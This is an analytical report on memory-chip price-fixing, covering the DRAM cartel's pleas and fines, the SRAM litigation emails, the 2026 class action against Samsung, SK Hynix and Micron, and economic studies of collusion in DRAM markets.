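| Samsung | $300 million | 6 (7 to 14 months) | €145.7 million |
| Hynix | $185 million | 4 (5 to 8 months) | €51.5 million |
| Infineon | $160 million | 4 (4 to 6 months) | €56.7 million |
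| Elpida, NEC and Hitachi | $84 million (Elpida) | 1 (7 months) | €41.3 million |
| Toshiba | none | none | €17.6 million |
| Mitsubishi | none | none | €16.6 million |
| Nanya | none | none | €1.8 million |
| Micron | none | none | none (immunity) |

Samsung and SK Hynix paid $485 million of the roughly $731 million in US fines, though some press reports attribute the whole total to them. The Department of Justice's *Three Samsung Executives Agree To Plead Guilty, Serve Jail Time* (2006) lists fines for Infineon and Elpida that bring the corporate total to $729 million. It also reports that 11 executives had by then agreed to pay $250,000 each, which adds $2.75 million.

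The cartel's fines are a poor guide to how much it raised prices. US sentencing guidelines start from 20% of the sales that the conspiracy affected, whatever the actual overcharge. For Samsung, 20% of $1.2 billion was $240 million. Multipliers for the company's size and conduct raised this to a range of $384 million to $768 million, and prosecutors then recommended $300 million in return for Samsung's cooperation. The calculation left out Samsung's sales of graphics memory, so the fine is not evidence that makers of graphics cards paid prices fixed by the cartel.

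Elpida's $84 million penalty mostly reflected the conduct of its parents, NEC and Hitachi, which had created it as a joint venture. The parents had made $322 million of the $425 million in affected sales, according to the Department of Justice's *United States and Elpida Memory, Inc.'s Joint Sentencing Memorandum* (2006). Both avoided prosecution by agreeing to cooperate. Elpida planned to fund only $9.5 million of the penalty itself, as Silicon Semiconductor reported in *Elpida reaches settlement on antitrust investigation*.

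Kim's 14 months in prison was, at the time, the longest term for a foreign defendant in a US price-fixing case, according to the Department of Justice's *Sixth Samsung Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty* (2007). Gary Swanson, a Hynix sales executive in the United States, fought the charge that he had joined the conspiracy. Hynix had admitted the conspiracy three years before his trial, but the jury twice told the judge that it could not agree, and she declared a mistrial in March 2008, as May reported in *Mistrial Declared in DRAM Price Fixing Suit Against Executive* (2008). Prosecutors dropped the case later that month, according to Ernst's *No 2nd Trial For Exec In DRAM Price-Fixing Suit* (2008).

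The EU case was the Commission's first cartel settlement, a procedure in which companies acknowledge their part in a cartel in return for a 10% cut in the fine. Like the American pleas, the decision is a reliable record that the cartel existed, but it contains less detail than a trial would have produced.

US prosecutors did not ask the courts to order repayment, because buyers could recover a multiple of their losses by bringing their own civil suits. The computer companies Sun and Unisys each sued, and Judge Phyllis Hamilton (2007), in *Sun Microsystems Inc. v. Hynix Semiconductor Inc*, denied two motions to dismiss claims in this group of suits and deferred a third. The manufacturers eventually paid about $310 million to settle with indirect purchasers, meaning people and organisations that had bought products containing the chips.

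### Emails between rivals in the SRAM case

Static random-access memory (SRAM) is faster than DRAM but takes up more silicon per bit. Buyers accused Samsung, Cypress Semiconductor and other manufacturers of fixing SRAM prices between 1996 and 2006. Cypress asked for summary judgment, which ends a case before trial if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. Judge Claudia Wilken of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained her refusal in *Order Denying Cypress' Motion for Summary Judgment or Partial Summary Judgment* (2010).

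Samsung's staff met competitors regularly from 1998 to 2004, in Japan, Korea and Taiwan. They exchanged production volumes, prices and information about major customers, often writing the figures on a whiteboard. W.M. Lee, who led Samsung's SRAM marketing group, generally cared more about rivals' output than their prices, because he could use it to predict a shortage or a glut and decide whether to raise or lower his own prices. In one message he explained that Samsung would avoid oversupplying Intel by cutting production and switching to a different product.

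That message is close to what the present plaintiffs would need. Each DRAM maker could have decided alone to move wafers from conventional memory to HBM, but one that wrote to a competitor about the plan would find it hard to explain the move as an independent business decision.

Cypress did not attend the whiteboard meetings. Its managers nevertheless exchanged information with Samsung and others, and they left a trail of emails:

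- In December 1999 Gary Scotch, a Cypress account manager, had lunch with Joo Bong Ra of Samsung. He told colleagues that Samsung was trying to hold its prices and had withdrawn some planned cuts. He added: "It may be best not to save this on your hard disk."
- In April 2000 John Bugee of Samsung reported Cypress's current prices to his colleagues. Intel was pressing Cypress for a reduction, and Bugee wrote that he had encouraged Cypress to raise its price significantly instead.
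- In June 2001 a Hynix manager invited Ra, who had by then moved to Cypress, to a meeting of suppliers. The invitation argued that suppliers with accurate information could control the market. Cypress's lawyer called the meeting "questionable at best, illegal at worst". Ra did not accept but asked the Hynix manager to stay in touch.
- In March 2002 Ra told colleagues that he had been talking to several suppliers about raising SRAM prices.

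Cypress argued that the employees who had talked were junior. Wilken replied that Scotch negotiated prices with customers and reported to the executives who set them. She contrasted this with an earlier baby food case, in which a court gave little weight to price gossip among salespeople who had no authority over prices.

The company also had an innocent explanation, which was that it wanted to calculate its market share and published figures were often nine months old. That plausibly explains why it wanted rivals' past revenue. It explains less well why the companies exchanged forecasts and prices for named customers, or why Scotch was nervous about keeping a copy.

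Cypress's best argument was that it had charged low prices and gained market share throughout the alleged conspiracy. Samsung's managers complained to each other about this. One of them, Il Ung Kim, apparently the executive who later went to prison over DRAM, wondered whether Cypress was a "non-profit organization". Wilken did not think Cypress's low prices and growing share ruled out collusion. A company can join a cartel and cheat on it, and Cypress might have charged even less without the information it was getting.

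Her ruling only allowed the claims to go to a jury, but Cypress settled and no jury decided whether it had joined a conspiracy. One of the buyers' experts estimated their damages at $276 million, according to the court reporter Dinzeo.

### Direct evidence

Wilken wrote that the SRAM plaintiffs had no direct evidence of an agreement, despite these emails. Direct evidence proves the agreement without further inference. Examples include a participant's confession, a written agreement, or a recording of the rivals settling on a price. Ra's email comes close, but a juror would still have to infer that the suppliers he talked to had agreed to raise prices.

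The DRAM cartel left direct evidence because its members confessed. Kim admitted in his plea that he and his rivals had reached "understandings" on prices, and Samsung and Elpida admitted to price agreements in theirs. Without Micron's report and the confessions that followed, investigators might have had little more than the SRAM plaintiffs did: a record of who had talked to whom, and prices that seemed too high.

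### Nvidia, ATI and graphics processors

Nvidia and ATI were the main rivals in graphics processors when the Justice Department opened an inquiry into their pricing in 2006. AMD bought ATI that year and took on its legal exposure. Buyers filed more than 50 civil suits, which the federal court in San Francisco combined under Judge William Alsup.

The plaintiffs' lawyer produced a 2002 email from Dan Vivoli, Nvidia's senior vice-president of marketing, to Dave Orton, ATI's chief executive. According to Bicheno's *Email evidence unveiled in NVIDIA/ATI price fixing civil action* (2008), Vivoli wrote, "I really think we should work harder together on the marketing front." Infopackets' *Email Shows Evidence Of Nvidia Price-Fixing* described the executives' emails as suggestions for keeping prices high.

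Contact between a senior executive and the head of the main competitor deserves suspicion, and both men ranked well above the account managers in the SRAM case. But Vivoli's sentence is about marketing and mentions no price, customer or production volume. Rivals can lawfully promote a product category together, so a court would need other evidence to find that the companies had agreed on prices.

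Alsup refused to certify a class of indirect purchasers or a large class of direct buyers. He accepted only people who had bought graphics cards from the defendants' own websites, as Ernst reported in *Judge Certifies Limited Purchaser Class In GPU Case* (2008). Nvidia had never sold cards directly to consumers, so in practice this meant customers of ATI's site, according to PC Perspective's *NVIDIA and ATI Price Fixing Lawsuit gets Legal Backhand* (2008). Nvidia and AMD settled with the class for a combined $1.7 million.

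PC Perspective also reported that the grand jury had found no evidence of price-fixing, and it presented the narrow class as a consequence. That connection is doubtful, because class certification depends on whether the buyers' claims are similar enough to try together, and they may not be even if the defendants colluded. The small settlement likewise reflects how few buyers were in the class. The end of the criminal inquiry is more informative about whether the companies colluded, because prosecutors who had just convicted four DRAM makers closed it without charging either company.

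### What a 20-year-old conviction can prove

The DRAM pleas show that memory makers can collude even though their products change quickly and their prices swing widely. Ten companies did so for nearly four years, and an agreement among three would be easier to sustain.

The guilty pleas may do little to show whether the companies made a new agreement in the 2020s, as a dispute from the cartel's own period suggests. The chip designer Rambus sued Hynix and Micron, alleging that they had conspired to make its RDRAM memory scarce and expensive so that a rival design would win. It claimed $3.9 billion, or almost $12 billion after the tripling that antitrust law allows, according to Williams, Price and colleagues in *Rambus v. Micron & Hynix*. Although Samsung's guilty plea had covered RDRAM prices in 2001 and 2002, the jury found in 2011 that Rambus had not proved its case, as Evertiq reported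 in *Rambus may appeal antitrust decision* (2011).

Rambus could cite recent guilty pleas, and its case involved the same companies and overlapping years, but it alleged a different agreement and had to prove that one. The 2026 plaintiffs' case is further removed from the old cartel. The cartel's conduct ended in June 2002, before HBM existed, and the industry has since shrunk to three large producers.

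The convictions may also have changed the companies' behavior, but it is hard to know in which direction. Prison terms and nine-figure fines give managers a strong reason not to collude, but also a reason to avoid written records if they do. Immunity makes collusion riskier still, because all three makers know that Micron avoided a fine by reporting the others.

LitNews reported that Judge Wise refused in November to dismiss the 2026 suit, so the plaintiffs can now seek the makers' internal records. Judging by the SRAM emails, useful evidence would probably be an email showing that a manager with a say over how many wafers go to HBM received a rival's production plans from a source inside that rival. If the plaintiffs find no such evidence, they will have to ask the court to infer an agreement from the three companies' similar conduct.

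## Lawsuits that infer an agreement from parallel conduct

American courts can infer a price-fixing agreement from companies' behavior, even without a confession or an incriminating email. Since 2018, buyers have twice asked federal courts in California to draw that inference about Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. The first group lost before seeing any of the companies' internal documents. The second group sued in June 2026 and has already got further, mainly because of the companies' conduct from 2025 on.

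### The pleading test

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Companies accused under it usually begin with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the complaint fails even if its factual allegations are true. The judge hears no witnesses and looks almost entirely at the complaint. If the motion fails, the case can enter discovery, when the companies have to hand over internal documents and let the plaintiffs' lawyers question their employees.

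The current test comes from *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which telephone and internet subscribers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company could have stayed in its own territory for its own reasons. Plaintiffs now have to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, not merely possible. Parallel conduct alone never meets that standard, as Tom's Hardware explained in July 2026.

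The best evidence of an agreement is usually inside the companies, but buyers can't get it until they persuade a judge that an agreement is plausible. So they have to find plus factors in public announcements, prices and reports from customers. Plus factors can include conduct that would hurt a firm acting alone, suspicious communications, and meetings at which rivals could have struck a deal.

Judge Bea's 2015 opinion in *In re Musical Instruments*, written for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, gives an idea of how strong a plus factor has to be. A large retailer had pressed guitar makers individually to set minimum advertised prices for their instruments. The makers adopted similar policies, but each had its own reason to please an important customer, and the court refused to infer that they had agreed among themselves. Under that decision, an act against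 self-interest has to be "so perilous in the absence of advance agreement" that no reasonable firm would risk it.

In 2023 the same court revived a suit by the electronics manufacturer Flextronics against makers of inductors, small components that store energy in a magnetic field. Shearman's *Ninth Circuit Green Lights Flextronics’ Antitrust Suit Against Panasonic* lists the plus factors that counted, including statements at trade association meetings warning members not to reduce prices, and the companies' alleged part in similar conspiracies over capacitors and resistors. Flextronics could therefore allege what people had said at the meetings, as well as that they had met. The decision is not a binding precedent, as Hausfeld's *Recent Ninth Circuit decision illustrates what it takes to satisfy the Twombly* notes, but it shows that a case can pass the test without direct evidence.

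### The 2016–2018 price rise

DRAM prices roughly doubled in 2016 and 2017 while all three makers slowed the growth of supply. The law firm Hagens Berman sued them in 2018. According to a district court ruling published by FindLaw, the judge dismissed an early version of the complaint from indirect purchasers. The judge accepted that the makers had reduced supply at the same time, but found nothing to distinguish a conspiracy from conscious parallelism. The plaintiffs had also failed to show that they paid more for their electronic devices as a result.

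The district court dismissed the case in 2020, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in March 2022. The plaintiffs had put forward eight "plus factors". According to the court's summary of *In re DRAM Indirect Purchaser Antitrust Litigation* (2022), the judges considered the factors individually and together, and found that they did not amount to the "something more" that the law requires. The judges thought the makers' conduct was "more likely explained by lawful, unchoreographed free-market behavior".

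Much of the case concerned sales that the makers had passed up. With prices rising, any one of them could have produced more and taken customers from the others. But like the Cournot firms in the three-firm example, each maker also had its own reason not to oversupply a recovering market. The courts therefore found the makers' restraint consistent with each of the three deciding independently.

The plaintiffs also cited statements in the trade press about supply discipline and the makers' attendance at the same industry events, but neither helped their case. Executives have ordinary reasons to assure investors that they won't overbuild, and people who work in the same industry go to the same conferences. Aryal and colleagues' airline study suggests that public statements can nevertheless help firms coordinate, but it compared many separate markets. The three memory makers sell in one world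 market, so a court can't make that comparison.

The makers' old price-fixing convictions were the only factor that helped the plaintiffs, and they helped only slightly. A company that has fixed prices before may be more likely to do it again, but the DRAM cartel had ended 14 years before prices rose in 2016.

Considering the factors together could not save the complaint if each was about as likely without an agreement as with one. Rivals would attend a trade conference whether or not they were colluding, so their attendance should not change the estimated chance of collusion, and neither should eight facts of that kind. A fact that is five times as likely with an agreement as without one would raise an initial 10% chance of collusion to about 36%. Judges do not make this calculation, but it shows why one such fact can matter more than many that are equally likely either way.

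The full Ninth Circuit declined in May 2022 to reconsider the decision (Simpson, 2022, *Full 9th Circ. Won't Review Antitrust Suit Against Chipmakers*). A separate group of direct purchasers then dropped its own appeal, according to *Making History*, a brochure from Samsung's law firm, O'Melveny. No plaintiff had obtained the makers' internal records, so the courts never decided whether the companies had colluded. China's market regulator had opened its own investigation in May 2018.

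### The 2026 complaint

The 17 plaintiffs in the new case, *Garciaguirre v. Samsung*, are indirect purchasers from five states. Federal law generally reserves damages for direct purchasers, so they are also suing under the laws of California, Florida, Minnesota, New York and Wisconsin. They want to represent everyone who bought products containing conventional DRAM during the price surge (Saleem, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix, And Micron Now Face A US Federal Class-Action Lawsuit*). They cite Apple's price increases for iPads and Macs to show that the cost reached consumers, addressing a weakness of the 2018 case.

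According to Law360's *Major Chipmakers Sued For Price-Fixing Amid 'RAMpocalypse'*, the plaintiffs claim that the makers worsened an existing shortage, so the plaintiffs do not need to deny that AI has increased demand. They allege that the three companies, which had more than 91% of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2025, did not meaningfully expand conventional capacity while prices rose by 697%, or almost eightfold, in 18 months.

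Saleem and TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Face U.S. Class-Action Lawsuit Over Alleged DRAM Supply* (2026) instead give a rise of about 700% over four years. If the four-year and 18-month periods both end in mid-2026, both figures can be right only if DRAM cost about the same at the end of 2024 as in mid-2022. The choice of period affects the argument because a four-year rise seems to follow from production cuts in late 2022, while an 18-month rise began long after them.

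The companies moved to dismiss the complaint in September, calling it a "repackaged version" of the suit that the Ninth Circuit had rejected (Law360, *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*). They also argued that the new allegations about the AI boom did not fix the earlier suit's defects (MLex, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron move to dismiss US DRAM price-fixing claims*, 2026). Samsung and SK Hynix stressed that the plaintiffs could point to no "smoking gun" and no private exchange of information (서, *삼전·하이닉스 D램 담합소송…각하 실패 땐 내부자료 열린다*, 2026).

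Judge Wise denied the motion on 14 November 2026. LitNews, a partly automated legal news service, gives the most detailed account of her order, and two conventional outlets confirm its main points. Tom's Hardware reported that she refused to treat the suit as "a rerun" of the 2018 case and compared the makers to "hawks flying in formation". TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring to inflate RAM* (2026) also reported the denial and described the customer questionnaires that feature in the case. Only LitNews covers how she ruled on each of the other allegations.

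### The production cuts of 2022 and 2023

SK Hynix announced a production cut in October 2022, and Micron followed three weeks later, in November. Samsung announced its cut on 7 April 2023, about four and a half months after Micron. The plaintiffs allege that the companies used inventory management as a pretext for reducing supply. The companies answered that the gaps between the announcements undercut any claim that they acted in parallel.

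Wise disagreed, writing that Samsung's wait was "not such an unreasonably long delay" that it ruled out parallel conduct at this stage. Her finding means the cuts count as similar behaviour, but it does not make them a plus factor. The plaintiffs still need other facts to suggest that the cuts resulted from an agreement.

The cuts are weak evidence of an agreement. They came during the worst memory slump in more than a decade, when SK Hynix and Micron were losing money and each had its own reason to produce less. Samsung's behaviour also weakens the plaintiffs' case, because a company that had already agreed to cut production would not be expected to hold out for months while its rivals cut theirs. The plaintiffs could reply that the makers reached their agreement in the spring of 2023, after Samsung had seen what holding out cost. Paha's review of European cartels gives this reply some support,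 since many of those cartels followed a period of tougher competition.

The cuts also came long before the price increase. If the alleged 18-month rise ended when the plaintiffs sued, it began around the end of 2024, some 20 months after Samsung's announcement. To connect the cuts to the increase, the plaintiffs would have to show that the makers kept output low after demand recovered.

### HBM contracts and the closure of Crucial

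The plaintiffs' central claim is that the three makers moved into HBM together and used it as a pretext to cut the supply of conventional DRAM much further than HBM demand required. The companies replied that booming AI demand was the "obvious and non-conspiratorial explanation" for their conduct.

Wise agreed with the companies about the move to HBM itself. The plaintiffs acknowledged in their complaint that HBM was more profitable when the shift began, so each maker had a good reason to shift on its own. The claim that the cuts went further than necessary is easier to test. A company that moves 30,000 wafers a month from DDR5 to HBM still starts the same total number of wafers. If that total fell, the move to HBM cannot account for the whole reduction, and the company would need another reason, such as time lost while converting a line.

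Wise gave more weight to what the companies did around the time of the move. All three allegedly signed long-term contracts that committed their HBM output, while Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly refused such contracts to major buyers of conventional DRAM. On 3 December 2025, Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its 30-year-old consumer brand. These actions, together with the failure to expand when prices were at record highs, looked to her like decisions that "no reasonable firm would make without a prior agreement", at least at the pleading stage.

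That inference is open to challenge, because a seller that expects prices to rise gains by refusing to lock them in today. In a shortage it also risks little, because someone else will buy the chips if a rival signs the customer. The refusal would become risky only if the shortage ended soon, and by mid-2026 the investment firm Jefferies expected no meaningful relief before 2028. The plaintiffs' case on this point would be stronger if both companies had refused terms that a seller acting alone should have accepted, such as a high price floor with a large cash deposit.

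Micron's conduct also fits the theory poorly. The plaintiffs do not accuse it of refusing contracts, and it went on to sign 16 long-term agreements in 2026. Closing Crucial removed one way for consumers to buy memory but did not in itself reduce the number of chips Micron made. Tom's Hardware noted that the closure coincided with a shift of output to data-centre customers, who pay more. Even a profitable retail brand can earn less than selling the same chips to those customers, which could explain why Micron abandoned the business at what the plaintiffs stress was the most profitable point in its history.

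According to TechSpot, the plaintiffs argue that in a competitive market at least one company would have raised output to win sales, which would have pushed the others to respond. The makers' failure to expand could therefore suggest an agreement, but it could also reflect how expensive and slow it is to build a factory. Tom's Hardware estimates that a new leading-edge DRAM factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes years to start production. A company that started building one after the first price increases would have had little extra memory to sell 18 months later. The plaintiffs' argument is stronger for capacity that the makers could have used at once, such as idle tools or wafers not yet committed to HBM.

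### Delayed factories

The plaintiffs allege that Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new DRAM plants. Wise compared this to a 1990 petroleum case, in which the Ninth Circuit observed that changes in refinery capacity "are not readily reversible". A seller can reverse a price increase the next morning if its rivals do not follow, but it may lose sales for years if it gives up capacity. Giving up capacity without some assurance about what rivals will do is therefore a larger risk.

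The comparison is less exact for a factory that hasn't been built. A company that delays a project loses time but can resume it later, whereas it can't recover the money spent on a completed factory that nobody needs. This irreversibility also gives each maker a reason to wait. Boyer and colleagues used a model of investment to show that two rivals can delay at the same time, and build at the same time, without having agreed to.

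AI demand explains the move to HBM more easily than it explains a delay in building a DRAM factory, because more demand makes a new factory more attractive. The companies need a different reason for a delay, such as doubt that the boom would last, a shortage of equipment or problems with construction. Makers were losing money in 2023, so a decision to suspend a project then needs little explanation, but a decision to keep it suspended through the price surge of 2025 and 2026 is harder to explain.

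### DDR4 and Chinese competition

Between April and June 2025, all three makers announced they would wind down mainstream DDR4, although the plaintiffs say it "remained in wide use". The companies responded that their exit timelines differed, and they pointed to rising Chinese production. Wise found the conduct parallel because the complaint put all three decisions in the same quarter. She criticised the companies for offering no other reason for a "sudden, rapid, and coordinated exit".

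The fear of Chinese competition "is not in the complaint", she wrote, and a judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally cannot rely on the defendants' own version of events. She did not decide whether that fear explained the companies' conduct, and they will be able to present evidence for it later.

Competition from a cheap new supplier could explain much of the parallel conduct, because it threatens all three established makers at once, and they might well respond in the same quarter without speaking to one another. An agreement to abandon DDR4 would also have an obvious flaw, since an outsider could take the customers. CXMT, the main Chinese maker, is also expanding its DDR5 output with state support. Tom's Hardware argues that lasting gains by CXMT would undermine the claim that the three face no competitive pressure.

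Low Chinese prices can justify a plan made in early 2025 to leave the DDR4 market, but they are a less convincing reason to stay out a year later, after prices had soared. By then the three makers might have converted their production lines or promised the wafers to other customers. If they had not, the plaintiffs could ask why none of them reversed its decision.

The claims about DDR3, an even older generation, failed. The plaintiffs had acknowledged that Micron kept making it, which Wise called "neither parallel temporally nor parallel in kind".

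### The customer questionnaires

The plaintiffs allege that in January 2026 all three companies began asking customers nearly identical questions before selling to them. TechSpot reported that the questions were about how buyers planned to use the memory, and that the information came from a customer. Wise wrote that this allegation would "strongly support a plausible inference of conspiracy".

The companies again pointed to AI demand, but Wise was not persuaded, because the boom and the move to HBM had begun years before the questions. The companies also objected that nobody had alleged an exchange of information about the vetting. Wise replied that the law does not require such direct evidence at this stage.

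Hoarding explains the timing better than the AI boom does. TrendForce expected contract prices for conventional DRAM to nearly double in the first quarter of 2026, so a customer with a contract signed earlier could have made a large profit by reselling or storing chips. Shortages also encourage duplicate orders. If a customer needs 100 units and asks each of three suppliers for 100, the suppliers together receive requests for 300. Each supplier would want to know what the customer really needed, especially when prices were rising fastest.

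Credit risk is a poorer explanation. A supplier that receives an order worth several times last year's has reason to check whether the customer can pay, but it would ask about cash, debts and guarantees, and would have less reason to ask what the chips were for. It could also demand payment in advance, as a seller in a shortage usually can.

Hoarding explains why each company asked questions in January but not why the questions were nearly the same. Three sales departments with the same worry would ask about similar things, but probably not in the same words or order. The similarity could have a lawful cause, such as a customer forwarding one supplier's form to another or the companies adapting the same compliance template. A private exchange between the makers would also explain it, and nothing in the public record so far rules out any of these possibilities.

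Even if the makers did share the questions, the plaintiffs would still have to prove an agreement to restrict the supply of DRAM. An understanding about how to catch hoarders is not such an agreement, though it would prove that the companies were in contact about customers during the shortage. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), cement makers had exchanged information about builders who ordered more than their projects needed in order to profit from rising prices. The Supreme Court held that this exchange, which protected the sellers from fraud, was lawful. That precedent would not protect the DRAM makers if they went on to decide together which customers to supply.

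The questionnaires are still the plaintiffs' best evidence, because near-identical wording needs a common source, while the other conduct can be explained by each company acting on its own. The strength of this evidence depends on how similar the forms are. Five shared questions about end use and resale would mean little, but 20 questions in the same order with the same unusual phrases would be hard to attribute to chance.

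### How the rulings differ

Ninth Circuit decisions bind Judge Wise, so where the new complaint repeated the old one, she followed the court's 2022 decision. The plaintiffs described meetings at industry conferences more fully than in the earlier case, but she declined to rely on this account because they had not identified what the companies exchanged there. Flextronics could cite warnings given at particular meetings, which suggests the kind of detail the plaintiffs' account lacked.

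| Issue | Ninth Circuit, 2022 | Judge Wise, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel conduct | Alleged adequately, according to the district court | Accepted for the 2022–23 cuts, HBM and DDR4; rejected for DDR3 |
| Failure to increase supply | Consistent with independent caution | Suspicious when combined with the HBM contracts and the closure of Crucial |
| Statements to investors | Insufficient | No stronger than in 2022 |
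| Industry events | Insufficient | Fuller allegations, but she did not rely on them |
| Market structure | Did not help the plaintiffs | Neutral |
| DDR4 exit | Happened later | Supports an agreement |
| Delayed factories | Not among the grounds for the 2022 decision | Supports an agreement |
| Near-identical customer questions | Happened later | Strongly supports an agreement |
| Result | Dismissal upheld | Case continues |

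The old convictions come up in both cases. TechSpot reported that Wise's decision refers to the earlier cartel, though it wrongly counted Micron among the companies that pleaded guilty. The convictions were even older by 2026, and her reported reasons for letting the case continue concern recent conduct.

She ruled only that an agreement was plausible, which is a lower standard than more likely than not. Some headlines implied that she had decided more. She assumed that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true and drew reasonable inferences in their favour. The companies may still show that the questionnaires differed, that the factory delays had separate causes or that Samsung and SK Hynix never refused the contracts.

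### Internal documents that could decide the case

The companies' answers to the complaint are due on 7 December 2026, and the judge has scheduled the first case management conference for 12 January 2027. As in the SRAM case, the most useful internal records would show what each company knew about its rivals and how it found out. A forecast of a competitor's output is ordinary if it comes from an earnings call or a market research firm.

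| Question | Records that would point to separate decisions | Records that would point to an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the customer questions? | Drafts by the company's own staff, or a form that a customer forwarded | A draft or list of questions received from a rival |
| Why did Samsung cut production in April 2023? | Forecasts of its own losses and unsold stock | Messages with SK Hynix or Micron about a cut before the announcement |
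| Why did wafers stay in HBM when DDR5 earned more? | Delivery commitments to HBM customers, or profit forecasts based on public data | Use of a rival's unpublished wafer plans |
| Why did a new factory wait? | A forecast that it would lose money even if rivals did not build | A factory that would have paid even if rivals built, together with assurances that they would wait |
| Why did the makers leave DDR4 in the same quarter? | Plans that predate the rivals' notices and cite Chinese prices | Advance knowledge of when the rivals would leave |
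| Why did Samsung and SK Hynix refuse long-term contracts? | A forecast that later sales would bring in more | Discussion of how the other would answer the same customer |

The dates of internal documents matter as much as their content. If Samsung's managers had chosen April 2025 for the DDR4 notice in a plan written the year before, a similar announcement by Micron would be weak evidence of an agreement. If they wrote the plan only days after a private call with Micron, a jury might infer one. Files about Crucial should show where Micron expected to send the chips and what it expected to earn from them.

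If the companies ask for summary judgment, the plaintiffs must go beyond a plausible story and produce evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently. The SRAM plaintiffs got past that stage with emails about prices and customers.

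## Statistical studies of memory-chip competition

Even plaintiffs with incriminating emails have to show how much an agreement raised prices, and they need economists to do that. Several economists have studied DRAM using market research firms' quarterly records of each maker's shipments. Their data end in 2011 or earlier, and most of them were not looking for collusion, but their work shows what can be learned about collusion from such records.

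### How fast costs fall

A new memory chip is expensive at first because most copies don't work. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, cite failure rates as high as 90% early in a chip's life and below 10% once engineers have gained experience. They used quarterly data from 1974 to 1992 on 32 firms and seven generations of DRAM to measure this learning by doing.

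On average, costs fell by 20% each time cumulative output doubled. A chip that cost $10 after the first million units would cost $8 after two million and $5.12 after eight million. A firm learned about three times as much from a unit it made itself as from one a rival made. Experience with one generation of chips helped little with the next.

The makers' costs were secret, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares by assuming that the firms were Cournot competitors. Under that assumption, marginal cost (after subtracting the future savings from learning) equals price × (1 − market share ÷ elasticity). The elasticity is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%, and they set it at 1.8. If a firm has 20% of the market and the price is $10, its inferred marginal cost is $8.89. But if the firms acted together as a monopoly, the same price would imply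 a cost of only $4.44. Because the method assumes competition, it cannot test for collusion.

The formula also assumes that chip makers have spare capacity. This was reasonable for 1978 to 1992, when they used between 43% and 78% of their wafer capacity. When factories are full, the formula counts scarcity rent as a production cost.

### How the makers respond to one another

A firm's output lowers its later costs, so rivals may respond to higher output by producing less. Zulehner's 1999 working paper, *Testing dynamic oligopolistic interaction*, used quarterly firm-level data from 1974 to 1996 to test whether DRAM makers take this effect into account. According to the estimates, they do. A simpler model, in which each firm commits to a production plan at the start, underestimated the conduct parameter (a single number that summarises how firms compete) by about 50% on average. The 2003 version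 of the paper covered five generations of chips instead of three and concluded that the simpler model probably overstates the gap between price and cost.

Siebert (2002), in *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects over the Life Cycle*, found slower learning and more competitive behaviour after accounting for each maker selling several generations of chips at once. The choice of model can therefore make the DRAM industry look more or less competitive. The weakest assumption in this kind of work is that one number can describe firms' behaviour over many years. If a cartel alternates between agreements and price wars, an average will not accurately describe its behaviour in either period.

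Makers also have to guess future demand. It takes about three months to expand a production line and another three to make the chips, so they decide on output about six months before they can sell it. Gardete (2016), in *Competing Under Asymmetric Information*, modelled what would happen if makers shared what they knew about demand. The data covered the production, capacity and costs of seven makers from 1991 to 2011, according to Zimmerman (2015), who described the research for Stanford's business school.

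In the model, pooling forecasts makes them more accurate, which benefits both the makers and their customers. Overproduction also harms the makers less than it would in many industries, because computer companies put more memory in each machine when it is cheap, so the price falls slowly.

Gardete's analysis is the best economic defence of information exchanges like those in the SRAM case, but it assumes that the makers keep competing after sharing their forecasts. The study period includes the 1998–2002 cartel, whose members exchanged information to fix prices. Gardete recommends judging information sharing case by case.

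### What the old cartel did to output

Asmat (2016), in *Collusion Along the Learning Curve*, used quarterly shipments from 1997 to 2011 to estimate the cartel's effect on production. The study compares 11 cartel members with the smaller firms outside the cartel. Its method, difference-in-differences, estimates the effect from how members' output changed relative to outsiders' while the cartel was active. Asmat counted April to November 2001 as a competitive period because the members were then trying to drive Hynix out of the market with a price war.

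The cartel had a clear effect only on the 16-megabit chip, the oldest of the three generations studied. Members' output of that chip fell by as much as 46% relative to that of outsiders, but part of the gap came from outsiders producing more. Asmat split the gap evenly into a 23% cut by members and a 23% increase by outsiders. Since members made about 76% of these chips, total output would have fallen by about 12%. The study's 95% confidence interval runs from 3.1% to 24.6%.

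The even split is the weakest assumption. If the whole gap came from members cutting back, total output would have fallen by about 35%.

For the newer 64-megabit and 128-megabit chips, Asmat found no statistically significant cut in output. Learning by doing could explain this, because making more of a new chip lowers future costs and so adds to the temptation to cheat. Firms that start making a chip early usually stay ahead. The correlation between order of entry and later output rank was only 0.43 for the 128-megabit chip, compared with 0.65 to 0.83 for the five other generations Asmat plotted, which suggests that some cartel members expanded at the others' expense.

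If the same pattern holds today, DDR4 would be easier to collude on than HBM. The three makers' exit from DDR4 in 2025 is therefore worth investigating, though companies also have ordinary reasons to retire an old product.

Asmat also reports that an economist working for companies that had bought DRAM directly from the cartel used monthly data and the makers' confidential costs to estimate the cut in the whole industry's output at between 0.8% and 13.6%. With an elasticity of 1, close to what Gardete and Siebert later found, a 13.6% cut would raise the price by about 16%, and a 0.8% cut by less than 1%. With Irwin and Klenow's elasticity of 1.8, the larger cut would raise the price by about 8%.

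That case settled, so no court ruled on the estimate. Other economists worked on related suits, but their public accounts give no figures. Bates White's *In re Dynamic Random Access Memory (DRAM) Antitrust Litigation* says the consultancy worked for several plaintiffs and rebutted opposing econometric analyses. CRA's *Oracle America Inc. v. Micron Technology Inc* says Oracle settled a few days after the consultancy filed its reports for Micron in March 2012. CRA's account is promotional, and the timing of the settlement does not show whose numbers were better.

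### Estimating an overcharge

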